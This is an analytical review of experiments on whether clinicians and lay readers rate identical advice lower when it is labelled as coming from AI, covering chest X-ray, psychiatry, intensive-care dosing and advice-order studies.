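In their second X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues reused the X-rays and the two source descriptions from 2021 and recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians. This time all the advice was correct, and for half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The team excluded two of the eight cases from the analysis because those X-rays had no arrows under either condition.

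The penalty for the AI label disappeared. For advice without arrows, ratings were 0.03 points higher under the AI label on the 7-point scale (p = 0.771). The abstract nevertheless includes the sentence "Physicians rated the quality of AI advice higher than human advice." The regression doesn't support that claim, and in the discussion the researchers write that they found no convincing evidence of either algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion.

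The results of the two X-ray experiments differ by more than one would expect from chance (p ≈ 0.01, treating the samples as independent). In the second experiment, radiologists' ratings under the two labels differed by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3 points, calculated from the published variances. That interval excludes the 0.53 points by which the AI label lowered ratings of correct advice in 2021.

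Gaube and colleagues suggest that the results of the two experiments differed because only the first included wrong advice. People may forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's, so two wrong diagnoses would damage CHEST-AI's reputation more than Dr. Johnson's. To support this, they compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across the two experiments. From the first experiment to the second, the average rose from 4.96 to 5.28 under the AI label but barely changed under the human label, from 5.28 to 5.26.

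If this explanation is correct, the penalty in 2021 wasn't purely a reaction to the word "AI". Some physicians must have noticed mistakes and then held them against the AI on cases where the advice was right, which would be algorithm aversion in the original, narrower sense.

But physicians weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. The second group took part two years later and may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, although the researchers found that neither attitudes toward AI nor self-reported knowledge of it explained the result. Existing data allow better tests. The 2021 experiment presented cases in random order, so its data could show whether radiologists penalised the AI before they saw its first mistake. In the psychiatrists' experiment, everything on the first visit was correct, so any penalty on that visit can't be a response to earlier errors.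 Both teams have made their data public.

### More agreement counted as better diagnosis

Physicians in the second X-ray experiment also diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labelled as coming from AI (odds ratio 2.10, p = 0.007). For a typical internal or emergency physician looking at an X-ray without arrows, the regression implies an increase from about 85% to about 92% correct.

The odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to advice without arrows, because the regression includes a separate term for the combination of label and arrows. With arrows, that term lowers the estimated odds ratio to about 1.2 (2.10 × 0.57), although the change was not significant. Averaged over both kinds of advice, accuracy was 3.15 percentage points higher with the AI label among radiologists and 4.22 points higher among the other physicians, but neither difference was significant on its own.

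The researchers scored diagnoses as in 2021, and all the advice was right, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the advice. A physician who clicked "agree" eight times without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The odds ratio shows that physicians were more willing to accept advice when they thought it came from AI, which helped them here but would have been over-reliance if the advice had been wrong.

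So this experiment can't show whether anyone checked the advice. Gaube and colleagues argue that their participants would probably have fallen for wrong advice too, because they accepted right advice about as often as the participants in 2021 had (p = 0.09). But how often people accept right advice is a poor guide to how often they accept wrong advice. In 2021 the radiologists accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than the other physicians did.

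Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label, by 0.32 points out of 7. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, which seems too small. Each radiologist saw only one label, so the comparison is between two groups of about 53 people, and the published variances imply a p-value nearer 0.01. The effect may still be real. Gaube and colleagues propose that radiologists think an AI system examines an X-ray differently from a person, so they take its agreement as stronger confirmation than a colleague's. A second opinion is indeed more informative if it comes from a source that tends to make different mistakes.

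### Clinicians who guessed the source

Other researchers have hidden the source and asked clinicians to guess it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took readers' letters and experts' replies from a Swedish newspaper's mental health advice column, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write alternative replies to the same letters. Then 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated the unlabelled replies from 1 to 5.

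The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. They gave GPT-4's replies similar or higher ratings than the experts' replies, but strongly preferred replies they believed an expert had written. They rated the scientific quality of those replies 3.75 on average, against 2.93 for the replies they attributed to AI. For emotional empathy, the ratings were 4.12 and 2.42.

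Franke Föyen and colleagues call this a bias toward expert advice, but the ratings may have caused the beliefs about who wrote the replies. A psychologist who finds a reply cold might give it 2 for empathy and, because she expects machines to be cold, guess that AI wrote it. She would have rated it just as low without being asked about the source. This can't happen in a source-label experiment, because the researchers randomly choose what to tell each participant about the source before the participant reads anything.

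Two details of the results point toward this reverse explanation. The gap in emotional empathy covers 43% of the length of the scale, while in the experiments that assigned labels at random the penalty was around a tenth. It would be surprising if a private guess had four times the effect of a plain statement from the researchers. The clinicians' guesses also came out slightly worse than chance. One would expect that if they credited experts with the replies they liked, because on average they liked GPT-4's replies better. (With a sample this small, 45% could also just be bad luck. The researchers had planned for at least 64 participants but stopped early.)

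Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from clinicians' beliefs about authorship by having them rate the same replies, randomly labelled as written by an expert or an AI. If the gap shrank to a few tenths of a point, most of the original association would have come from clinicians assuming that AI wrote the replies they disliked.

Evaluators can sometimes identify the source of a text even when it is hidden. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, asked 54 clinicians to rate replies to fictional patients in an online therapy programme. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of those from Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), three evaluators of advice about medicines could reliably pick out ChatGPT's answers without being told the source.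 But in *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), eight urologists recognised only 49% of newer models' research abstracts as AI-written.

When clinicians recognise AI writing, their ratings mix their view of the text with their view of AI. A label experiment separates the two. In the therapy study, clinicians rated the model's and the humans' replies almost equally for overall quality (4.00 and 3.96). This could mean that the clinicians had no bias, but it could also mean that the model's replies were better and that clinicians who recognised them marked them down.

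### Newer studies with language models

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing known with unknown sources. Five hospital physicians put 25 real clinical problems to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system had produced each one. Later they rated AI answers to 25 new problems without knowing the source. The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90).

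This is only weak evidence against a label penalty, because more than the physicians' knowledge changed between the two stages. The problems were different. In the first stage the physicians questioned the AI themselves and could ask up to ten follow-up questions per problem, while in the second they received finished answers from a researcher. The follow-up questions may have raised their satisfaction enough to hide a penalty. With only five physicians, the result also depends heavily on who they were.

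*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the description of a colleague rather than the label on a piece of advice. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital group, read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. The physician either didn't use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text), used it as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify a decision already made.

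The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool. The larger drop, 2.14 points, is about four times the radiologists' penalty on AI-labelled advice in 2021. But the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if their own institution had customised it (4.96).

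So clinicians may think less of a doctor who relies on AI even if they don't think the AI's advice is bad. Some of the drop in ratings is probably reasonable, since a physician who hands the main decision to a chatbot may be less skilled or less careful than one who doesn't need to. The experiment can't show how the clinicians would have rated the recommendation itself, but it suggests that doctors have a social reason to appear sceptical of AI advice if their colleagues look down on those who depend on it.

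### What differed between the experiments

In three experiments, clinicians rated identical clinical advice that was randomly labelled as coming from AI or from a human. To make the results comparable, the table gives the drop in ratings of correct advice under the AI label as a share of the rating scale's range.

| Experiment | Description of the AI | Description of the human | Wrong advice included | Penalty on right advice |
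|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 2021, radiologists | Named system, on par with experts | Named radiologist, on par with experts | 2 of 8 cases | 9% |
| X-rays, 2021, other physicians | Same | Same | 2 of 8 cases | 4%, not significant |
| Psychiatrists, summaries | AI | Patient's own psychiatrist | 2 of 4 visits | 10% |
| Psychiatrists, recommendations | AI | Patient's own psychiatrist | 2 of 4 visits | 12% |
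| X-rays, 2023, radiologists | Same as 2021 | Same as 2021 | None | None detected |

The comparison between the two X-ray experiments is the most informative because Gaube and colleagues used the same X-rays and the same descriptions of both sources in each. Neither the wording nor the task can therefore explain why the penalty disappeared. The remaining possible explanations are the absence of wrong advice, the arrows, the two-year gap, and differences between the participants. The arrows are an unlikely cause, since the penalty was also missing for advice without them.

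It is harder to say why psychiatrists penalised AI about as much as radiologists did. In their 2021 study, Gaube and colleagues told participants that the AI performed as well as experts. Maslej and colleagues report no such assurance, and they compared AI with a human who knew the patient. Both differences would lead one to expect a larger penalty from the psychiatrists. Either these differences matter less than they seem to, or something else in the psychiatrists' task made AI more acceptable. Doctors may think software is better suited to summarising a long note than to diagnosing a patient.

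All three experiments appeared by the middle of 2023, and ChatGPT had been available only since November 2022. Their participants were mostly judging an unfamiliar kind of tool, and 70% of the psychiatrists who answered the question rated their knowledge of AI 1 or 2 out of 5. Doctors who now use chatbots every week might mark down AI-labelled advice less because they have seen the tools work, or more because they have seen them fail.

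The closest later experiment tested medical students. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labelled "ChatGPT-generated" than when they were labelled "human-authored". They rated the questions that ChatGPT had actually written as more relevant than those by a human teacher. The label's effect on relevance was small, at most 6% of the 7-point scale, since all the average ratings lay between 5.64 and 6.00. Exam questions are also not clinical advice, and rating them poses no risk to a patient.

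## Whether the label penalty is particular to experts

Radiologists and psychiatrists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, and their scepticism could come from knowing the tasks. A radiologist may have seen software miss a tumour, for example. But people with no medical training might mark down AI-labelled advice by about as much. If they do, a doctor's low rating of that advice is poor evidence of expert insight.

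### Lay readers of medical advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two experiments with 2,280 members of the public. Participants read four short exchanges in which someone asked an online service a medical question and got an answer. The topics were giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave). ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a physician edited them and checked their accuracy. A third of the participants read that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third, correctly, that a physician and AI had produced them together.

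In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers 0.28 standard deviations less reliable under the AI label than under the physician label (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43), and 0.27 standard deviations less empathic. These differences are small. Assuming normally distributed ratings, a random reader who saw the physician label would rate reliability higher than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time.

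Readers rated answers labelled as coming from a physician working with AI 0.29 standard deviations less reliable than answers labelled as coming from a physician alone. This joint label did no better than the AI label, so the penalty looks like a reaction to the mention of AI rather than a worry that nobody competent had read the answer.

The second experiment used 1,230 people, representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and added a question about their willingness to follow the advice. Willingness fell by at least 0.31 standard deviations whenever the label mentioned AI. This drop was no smaller than the one in ratings of reliability and empathy, which fell by at least 0.21.

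At the end, participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who saw the physician label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who saw the AI label. With 410 people per label, the 95% interval for that difference is about 5 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Saving a link is also a weak test of reliance, since someone may be curious about a chatbot without intending to follow its advice.

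Most of these readers lacked the training to find fault in the answers, which a physician had already checked. People clearly don't need medical expertise to penalise an AI label.

### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

These effects are hard to compare with those among doctors, because the doctors' penalties are in points on a scale. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, report theirs in points too. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults advice to a fictional patient, attributed to a licensed nurse called Nurse Dobson, a specialised "AI nurse" built on medical data, or ChatGPT. The patients asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs to have children later.

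For the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The penalty is therefore 10% of the scale's range for the AI nurse and 8% for ChatGPT, close to the 9% to 12% by which the radiologists and psychiatrists marked down correct advice. The comparison is crude, because the tasks and questions differed and nobody had told the lay readers that the AI performed about as well as a nurse. Still, the similar penalties are some evidence that expertise doesn't make people much more suspicious of AI.

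Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, whether the patient should take the advice. The gaps on this question were 0.16 points for the AI nurse and 0.14 for ChatGPT, about 5% of the range. Landrum and colleagues also report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. They give 0.030 for credibility and 0.010 for taking the advice, but rounding exaggerates the difference, since their test statistics imply 0.028 and 0.012. By this measure, the source mattered a little over twice as much for what people thought of the advice as for what they thought the patient should do.

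The researchers also varied whether the advice agreed with common sense, and they said the surprising version was accurate too. For cholesterol, for instance, it endorsed full-fat dairy and recommended cutting carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, it recommended treating acid reflux because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

Readers found the surprising advice less credible, by 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. They marked it down by about the same amount whichever source they thought it came from (interaction p = 0.45 for credibility and 0.94 for taking the advice). So they did pay attention to what the advice recommended, but they judged it against their own expectations and marked down advice that was right.

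Landrum and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (correlation 0.18). According to the abstract, they also rated the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation was only −0.08 and not significant (p = 0.10). The label's effect on lay readers therefore seems to depend partly on their opinion of the medical profession, and not only on a general reaction to AI. Doctors belong to that profession, so some of the penalty they give AI-labelled advice may come from loyalty to colleagues.

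### Whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them

An experiment with only two labels can't show which one changed the ratings. Radiologists may have marked down the advice labelled CHEST-AI or marked up the advice labelled Dr. Johnson. Two experiments from 2026 included a group that saw no label, but both used lay participants.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Spotting a fallacy takes no specialist knowledge, so the lay participants could check the content themselves. The researchers told each group something different about who had written the comments, and asked how much people trusted the commenter.

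| Label on the comments | Logic of fallacious comments, from 1 to 5 | Trust in the commenter, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Readers rated fallacious comments 0.82 points lower under the AI label than under the human label, a fifth of the scale's range. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments just as low as people who saw the AI label. It therefore seems more likely that the human label made readers lenient than that the AI label made them read more closely.

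The time participants took is consistent with this. Those who saw either of the two mainly human labels took 25 minutes on average, and the others took a little over 28, a difference of about six seconds for each of the 32 comments. Perhaps people relaxed when they thought they were reading a person's opinion, or gave the person the benefit of the doubt when the reasoning was loose.

People probably read less carefully in ordinary conditions than they did in this experiment. Participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half of what they saw was faulty, so they had reason to be on guard. A physician, by contrast, expects most advice to be right. Participants also did not have to act on the comments.

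The results also conflict with the medical ones. Readers here gave "human with AI assistance" the same leniency as "human", whereas adding AI to a physician erased the physician's whole advantage in the medical experiments. Nahar and colleagues found that people took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by software. The word "AI" appeared in both labels, so it can't explain the penalty alone, and people also care whose ideas they think they are reading.

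A study of financial advice found a weaker version of the same result. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 US adults rate advice on eight money problems, such as paying off debt or holding too much of one stock. The same three researchers also published *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). Both papers report 285 participants from the same recruitment site, exclude anyone who finished in under two minutes, and use the same groups of labels, the same ten rating questions and eight scenarios that cross the same three features. They almost certainly describe one experiment, so they don't confirm the result independently.

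Kapadia and colleagues wrote each piece of advice in three styles, those of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, and kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw one that did not, and some saw no label. Compared with no label, the AI label did not significantly change any of the four judgements the researchers analysed first, including how knowledgeable the source seemed. The expert label raised perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.017).

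If the estimates for the AI and expert labels are about equally precise, the data are hard to reconcile with an AI label that lowers perceived knowledge by more than about 0.14 standard deviations. So in this experiment, as in the one on fallacies, people mostly gave higher ratings to text labelled as human and rated AI-labelled text about as they would have without a label.

The absence of a label isn't necessarily neutral, though. Participants who saw no label still rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of the ten questions, so they were responding to the style. Some readers in 2026 may also suspect that an unsigned comment comes from a chatbot. If so, the AI label would have confirmed what they already assumed, and matching ratings from the AI-label and no-label groups wouldn't show that people are indifferent to AI.

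The two finance papers also differ on whether an AI label makes people scrutinize advice more closely. *How People Evaluate* reports that ratings of the three styles differed most under the AI label and suggests that the label might heighten scrutiny, but it presents this as a descriptive comparison, not a confirmed effect. *Trustworthy FinAInce* reports that the effects of style and label mostly add together, without one changing the other, which leaves little support for that suggestion. All versions of the advice gave the same recommendation, so the experiment couldn't test whether the label helped anyone catch a mistake.

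### National security professionals and their advice

None of these lay results comes from a direct comparison with doctors. Logg and colleagues did compare experts and lay people on the same advice, but the experts were national security professionals and the label read "algorithm" rather than "AI". They recruited 70 of these professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, and 301 people from an online work site.

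Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. They answered, saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from humans, and then answered again. For the forecasts, the human advice was described as coming from competitors in a forecasting tournament.

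The professionals gave advice less weight than the lay participants did, by 0.60 standard deviations. Lay participants moved further towards the advice when the label named an algorithm, whereas the professionals heavily discounted it under both labels. The two groups differed significantly in how they responded to the labels (p = 0.025). The professionals therefore lacked the lay participants' algorithm appreciation, but this does not mean they penalised the algorithm.

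The professionals may have had a modest preference for algorithms that the experiment was too small to detect. Only 61 of them completed all four tasks, so about 30 saw each label. An experiment with groups of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the lay preference for algorithms in the researchers' other experiments was closer to 0.4.

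The professionals' reluctance to take advice seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Professionals and lay people did about equally well when the advice was labelled human. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, lay people did better than the professionals, because they moved toward the advice and the professionals didn't.

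It is unclear how much this reflects the professionals' judgement, because it depends on how three events turned out. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of passing 80,000 deliveries, which scored an excellent 0.08 because Tesla fell 3,770 cars short. If Tesla had delivered 5% more, the same advice would have scored a poor 1.28, and ignoring it would have looked wise. The advice gave sanctions over a cyberattack a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so it scored 1.55. Anyone who started with a higher estimate and moved toward that advice became less accurate. A test of whether the professionals could recognise poor advice would compare the weight they gave to each forecast, but the reported analysis pools the tasks.

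The pooling also hides whether the professionals' resistance came from expertise. The researchers included guessing a stranger's weight and forecasting car sales because national security work doesn't help with either. If the professionals ignored advice on those tasks as much as on sanctions, their job may have made them confident in general, or confident people may choose such jobs. The professionals were also older and more often male (67 of 70) than the other group. On average, they rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.73 out of 7.

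Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attorneys estimating jury verdicts gave a second opinion less weight than law students did. That advice came from people, so the result is some evidence that experts resist advice in general, not just advice from AI.

Lay people also underuse advice. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that an estimate came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved 24% of the way toward the single person's estimate and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's. The ideal is about 50% for a single adviser, and the researchers argue that it was 100% for the combined estimate. By that standard, participants fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm, even though they gave it more weight.

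It remains odd that lay people favour algorithms in these tasks but mark down AI in medicine. It probably matters which human the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with other ordinary participants, while the medical experiments used a physician or a nurse, and Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to any algorithm. People may also express more aversion to AI when they judge an imagined case than when they revise their own answer. The title of a 2024 preprint by Logg and Schlund, cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, suggests something like this. It would fit the pattern here, since the medical readers judged what a fictional patient should do, while the forecasters could win a prize for a better answer.

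### What expertise adds

Expertise doesn't obviously make the label penalty larger. Lay readers of health advice penalised the AI label about as much as radiologists and psychiatrists did, and the radiologists' penalty in 2021 was not reliably larger than other physicians'. Expertise may make people more reluctant to take any advice, though the evidence comes from one fairly small group of professionals and an older result about attorneys.

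There is better evidence for a difference in recognising errors, which the radiologists did much better than the other physicians in the 2021 study. Radiologists can check a suggestion against the X-ray. Landrum and colleagues' lay readers also reacted to the content of the advice, but they could compare it only with common sense, so they marked down advice that was accurate but unexpected.

That ability depends on knowing what disease looks like on a film, and radiologists know this no matter who is said to have written the advice. The AI label would improve the ability only if it made radiologists use their knowledge more often, and there was no sign of that in their 2021 ratings. The result on fallacies suggests a different risk, that experts check advice less when it appears to come from a respected colleague. Testing this would require a group of radiologists who see the same right and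 wrong advice with no label.

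## Why a lower rating may leave the decision unchanged

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but detected no matching change in their diagnoses. The experiment may have been too small to detect one. If the lower ratings really didn't affect diagnoses, the reason matters to hospitals. If the radiologists' scepticism was too mild to change their decisions, stronger scepticism might protect patients, but it probably wouldn't if they were only expressing a view about their profession.

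### A penalty too small to change the diagnosis

The simplest explanation, which Gaube and colleagues mention, is that the difference in ratings was too small to affect a clinical decision. A radiologist might be 90% sure of a diagnosis from Dr. Johnson and 85% sure of the same diagnosis from CHEST-AI. She would rate the AI's advice slightly lower but accept the diagnosis from either source. The label could change her answer only if she was already close to rejecting the diagnosis.

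The effect of wrong advice gives a rough estimate of how much the label should matter. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, and accepted it 41 percentage points less often. At that rate, the label penalty of about half a point should have reduced acceptance by 15 to 20 percentage points, which is close to the largest effect on wrong advice consistent with the 2021 data. So the penalty isn't obviously too small to affect decisions. A more likely explanation is that a point lost because of the label means something different from a point lost because the findings don't fit the X-ray.

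### Opinions about the adviser

Two of the four rating questions, on trust and on future consultation, were about the adviser in general. A radiologist can distrust CHEST-AI and still accept its diagnosis of a collapsed lung because she can see the collapse on the X-ray herself. Her decision doesn't rely on the software, so her distrust doesn't affect it.

This explanation works well for correct advice but less well for wrong advice, half of which the radiologists also accepted. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, but the others must have been influenced by the adviser, so their opinion of the adviser should have affected their decision. The explanation also doesn't fit the experiment by Maslej and colleagues, in which psychiatrists agreed less with a specific, correct recommendation for one patient when they thought AI had made it.

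In their 2023 X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found some evidence that ratings and decisions depend on different things. They measured attitudes toward AI by asking physicians how much they agreed with three statements, such as "AI poses a threat to my career". Physicians with more positive attitudes rated the advice higher, by 0.13 points for each point on the attitude scale (p = 0.023), but were no more likely to accept it (odds ratio 0.99, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.26). Physicians who reported knowing more about AI accepted the advice more often (odds ratio 1.34, p = 0.042) but didn't rate it significantly higher.

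I wouldn't put much weight on this. About half of these physicians believed the advice came from a human, so the attitude questions may partly have identified people who rate everything generously. All the advice was also correct and physicians accepted most of it, so attitudes could make little difference.

### Professional attitudes and socially desirable answers

Gaube and colleagues also raise the possibility of socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that one thinks will make a good impression. Radiologists may feel that they ought to be wary of software that reads X-rays. They have some reason to feel this way, since the clinicians surveyed by Yang and colleagues thought less of a physician who relied on generative AI. Radiologists can express wariness by giving the advice a low rating without changing their diagnosis, whereas rejecting a diagnosis that looks right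 would mean getting the case wrong.

The researchers measured how strongly participants identified with the medical profession, how much they valued professional autonomy, and what they thought of AI. The label penalty stayed about the same when they controlled for these factors, but this isn't evidence against attitudes as the cause. Because the researchers assigned labels at random, the two groups had similar attitudes to begin with, so controlling for attitudes would hardly change the penalty even if attitudes caused all of it. It would be more informative to test whether the penalty was larger among radiologists who identified more strongly with their profession, which the public data would allow.

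Other findings count against the explanation more directly. Participants answered anonymously and saw only one label, so they had no obvious sign that anyone was comparing AI with humans. The penalty also disappeared in the 2023 experiment, although a settled professional attitude should have produced it again. Lay readers of health advice, who have no medical profession to defend, penalised the AI label by a similar amount.

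### Doses in intensive care

A numerical answer can reveal a small effect of advice that a yes-or-no diagnosis would hide. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors the records of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. There is no agreed correct dose for such patients, so the researchers measured how much advice changed the prescription, not whether it improved it.

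After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under four conditions. In one condition, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the other three, the doctor also saw either a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with a basic explanation. The explanation listed the five features that mattered most in matching the patient to similar ones. Other doctors treated the same patients under different conditions, so the researchers could estimate how far each kind of information shifted the dose.

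| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid, ml per hour | Shift in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Doses given by other doctors | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The p-values compare each condition with the patient's data alone. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI suggestions influenced doctors more than the information about their peers did, but they don't report a direct comparison, and the table doesn't show a clear difference. The standard deviations for fluid are 86 and 83 ml per hour. If these describe the variation across the 24 patients, a gap of 20 ml per hour could easily be due to chance. The researchers also counted a shift in either direction as positive, and two groups of doctors would never choose exactly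 the same doses, so part of every figure is noise.

This wasn't a label experiment either, because the AI's doses differed from the other doctors' doses. The AI also gave a single number, while the chart showed a range, in which many doctors could have found support for the dose they already preferred.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the doctors how likely they would be to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.55 among doctors still in training and 2.16 among senior doctors, both below the midpoint, even though the AI's doses had just changed what these doctors prescribed.

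The researchers had also scored the doctors' enthusiasm for AI beforehand, using four questions. More enthusiastic doctors chose doses only very slightly closer to the AI's (enthusiasm and distance from the AI's dose correlated at −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for vasopressor, neither significant). The p-values imply about 500 prescriptions, which gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.01 for each correlation. Even a correlation of −0.16 would mean that enthusiasm accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how close doctors came to the AI's dose. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained doses. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate AI explanations for clinicians.

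I think the correlations somewhat overstate the separation between attitudes and behaviour, because distance from the AI's dose is an imperfect measure of its influence. A sceptic who would have prescribed that dose anyway seems to have followed the AI, while an enthusiast who moved a long way towards it may still end up far from it. The AI's dose must also have been much more unusual for some patients than for others, which would obscure differences between doctors. A better measure would be how far enthusiasts and sceptics moved, for each patient, from what doctors prescribed without advice.

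### When the advice comes first

The physicians in the 2021 study read a suggested diagnosis before they had formed their own. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored them, so that they started from the suggested diagnosis and looked for evidence to confirm it. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" might look for a hazy patch, find a faint one, and never examine the top of the lung, where the real problem is. The radiologist would search the same way whoever had suggested pneumonia, but would still know the source when rating the advice.

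If this is right, doctors who judge a case before seeing the advice should rely on it less. The label should also matter more to them, because they must decide whether the source is good enough to justify changing their answer.

The review by Jackson and colleagues identified one clinical study that compared the two orders, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). It contains two experiments with simulated AI advice. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with advice that was right 80% of the time. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with advice that was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the clinicians were right when the advice came without an explanation.

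| Readers | No advice | Own judgement first, then advice | Advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less experienced radiologists | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more experienced radiologists | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

Cabitza and colleagues report that seeing the advice first led to significantly higher accuracy in both experiments. For the knee scans, though, the table shows this advantage mainly in cases where the AI also highlighted the areas of the scan it rated most relevant. In those cases, less experienced radiologists were right 73% of the time when they judged first and 83% when they saw the advice first. For more experienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 86%.

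Simple anchoring doesn't easily explain the ECG result. Readers who adopted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, but those who saw the advice first were right 82% or 83% of the time. Even if they were right in every case with correct advice, they must also have been right in at least 40% of the cases with wrong advice, so they often rejected wrong advice despite seeing it first.

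People who judge a case before seeing advice may anchor on their own answer. The ECG experts barely improved after seeing the advice, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people hold on to their first answer even when the AI correctly contradicts it. Another possibility is that the advice helped readers by naming a condition. Those who judged first had to write a diagnosis in their own words, and a novice may recognise the right diagnosis without being able to come up with it.

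Neither experiment varied the source label, so they can't show whether the label matters more to a clinician who has already committed to an answer. Experiments by Logg and colleagues give some support for this idea, because participants guessed first and then moved further toward the advice under one label than under the other. But those participants were lay people giving numerical answers, and either difference could explain why the label had a visible effect.

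Doctors who commit to an answer first can still be influenced. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses before they saw the AI's recommendation, then changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

Gaube and colleagues had proposed a different way to reduce over-reliance, giving AI advice only when the doctor asks for it, and Gaube later helped test this on people without medical training. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In half of the trials the AI's answer appeared with the photographs, and in the other half participants could request it, which they did about 27% of the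 time. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When participants didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers, and when they did ask, they agreed with it more than when its answer appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, and so least able to notice that the advice was wrong.

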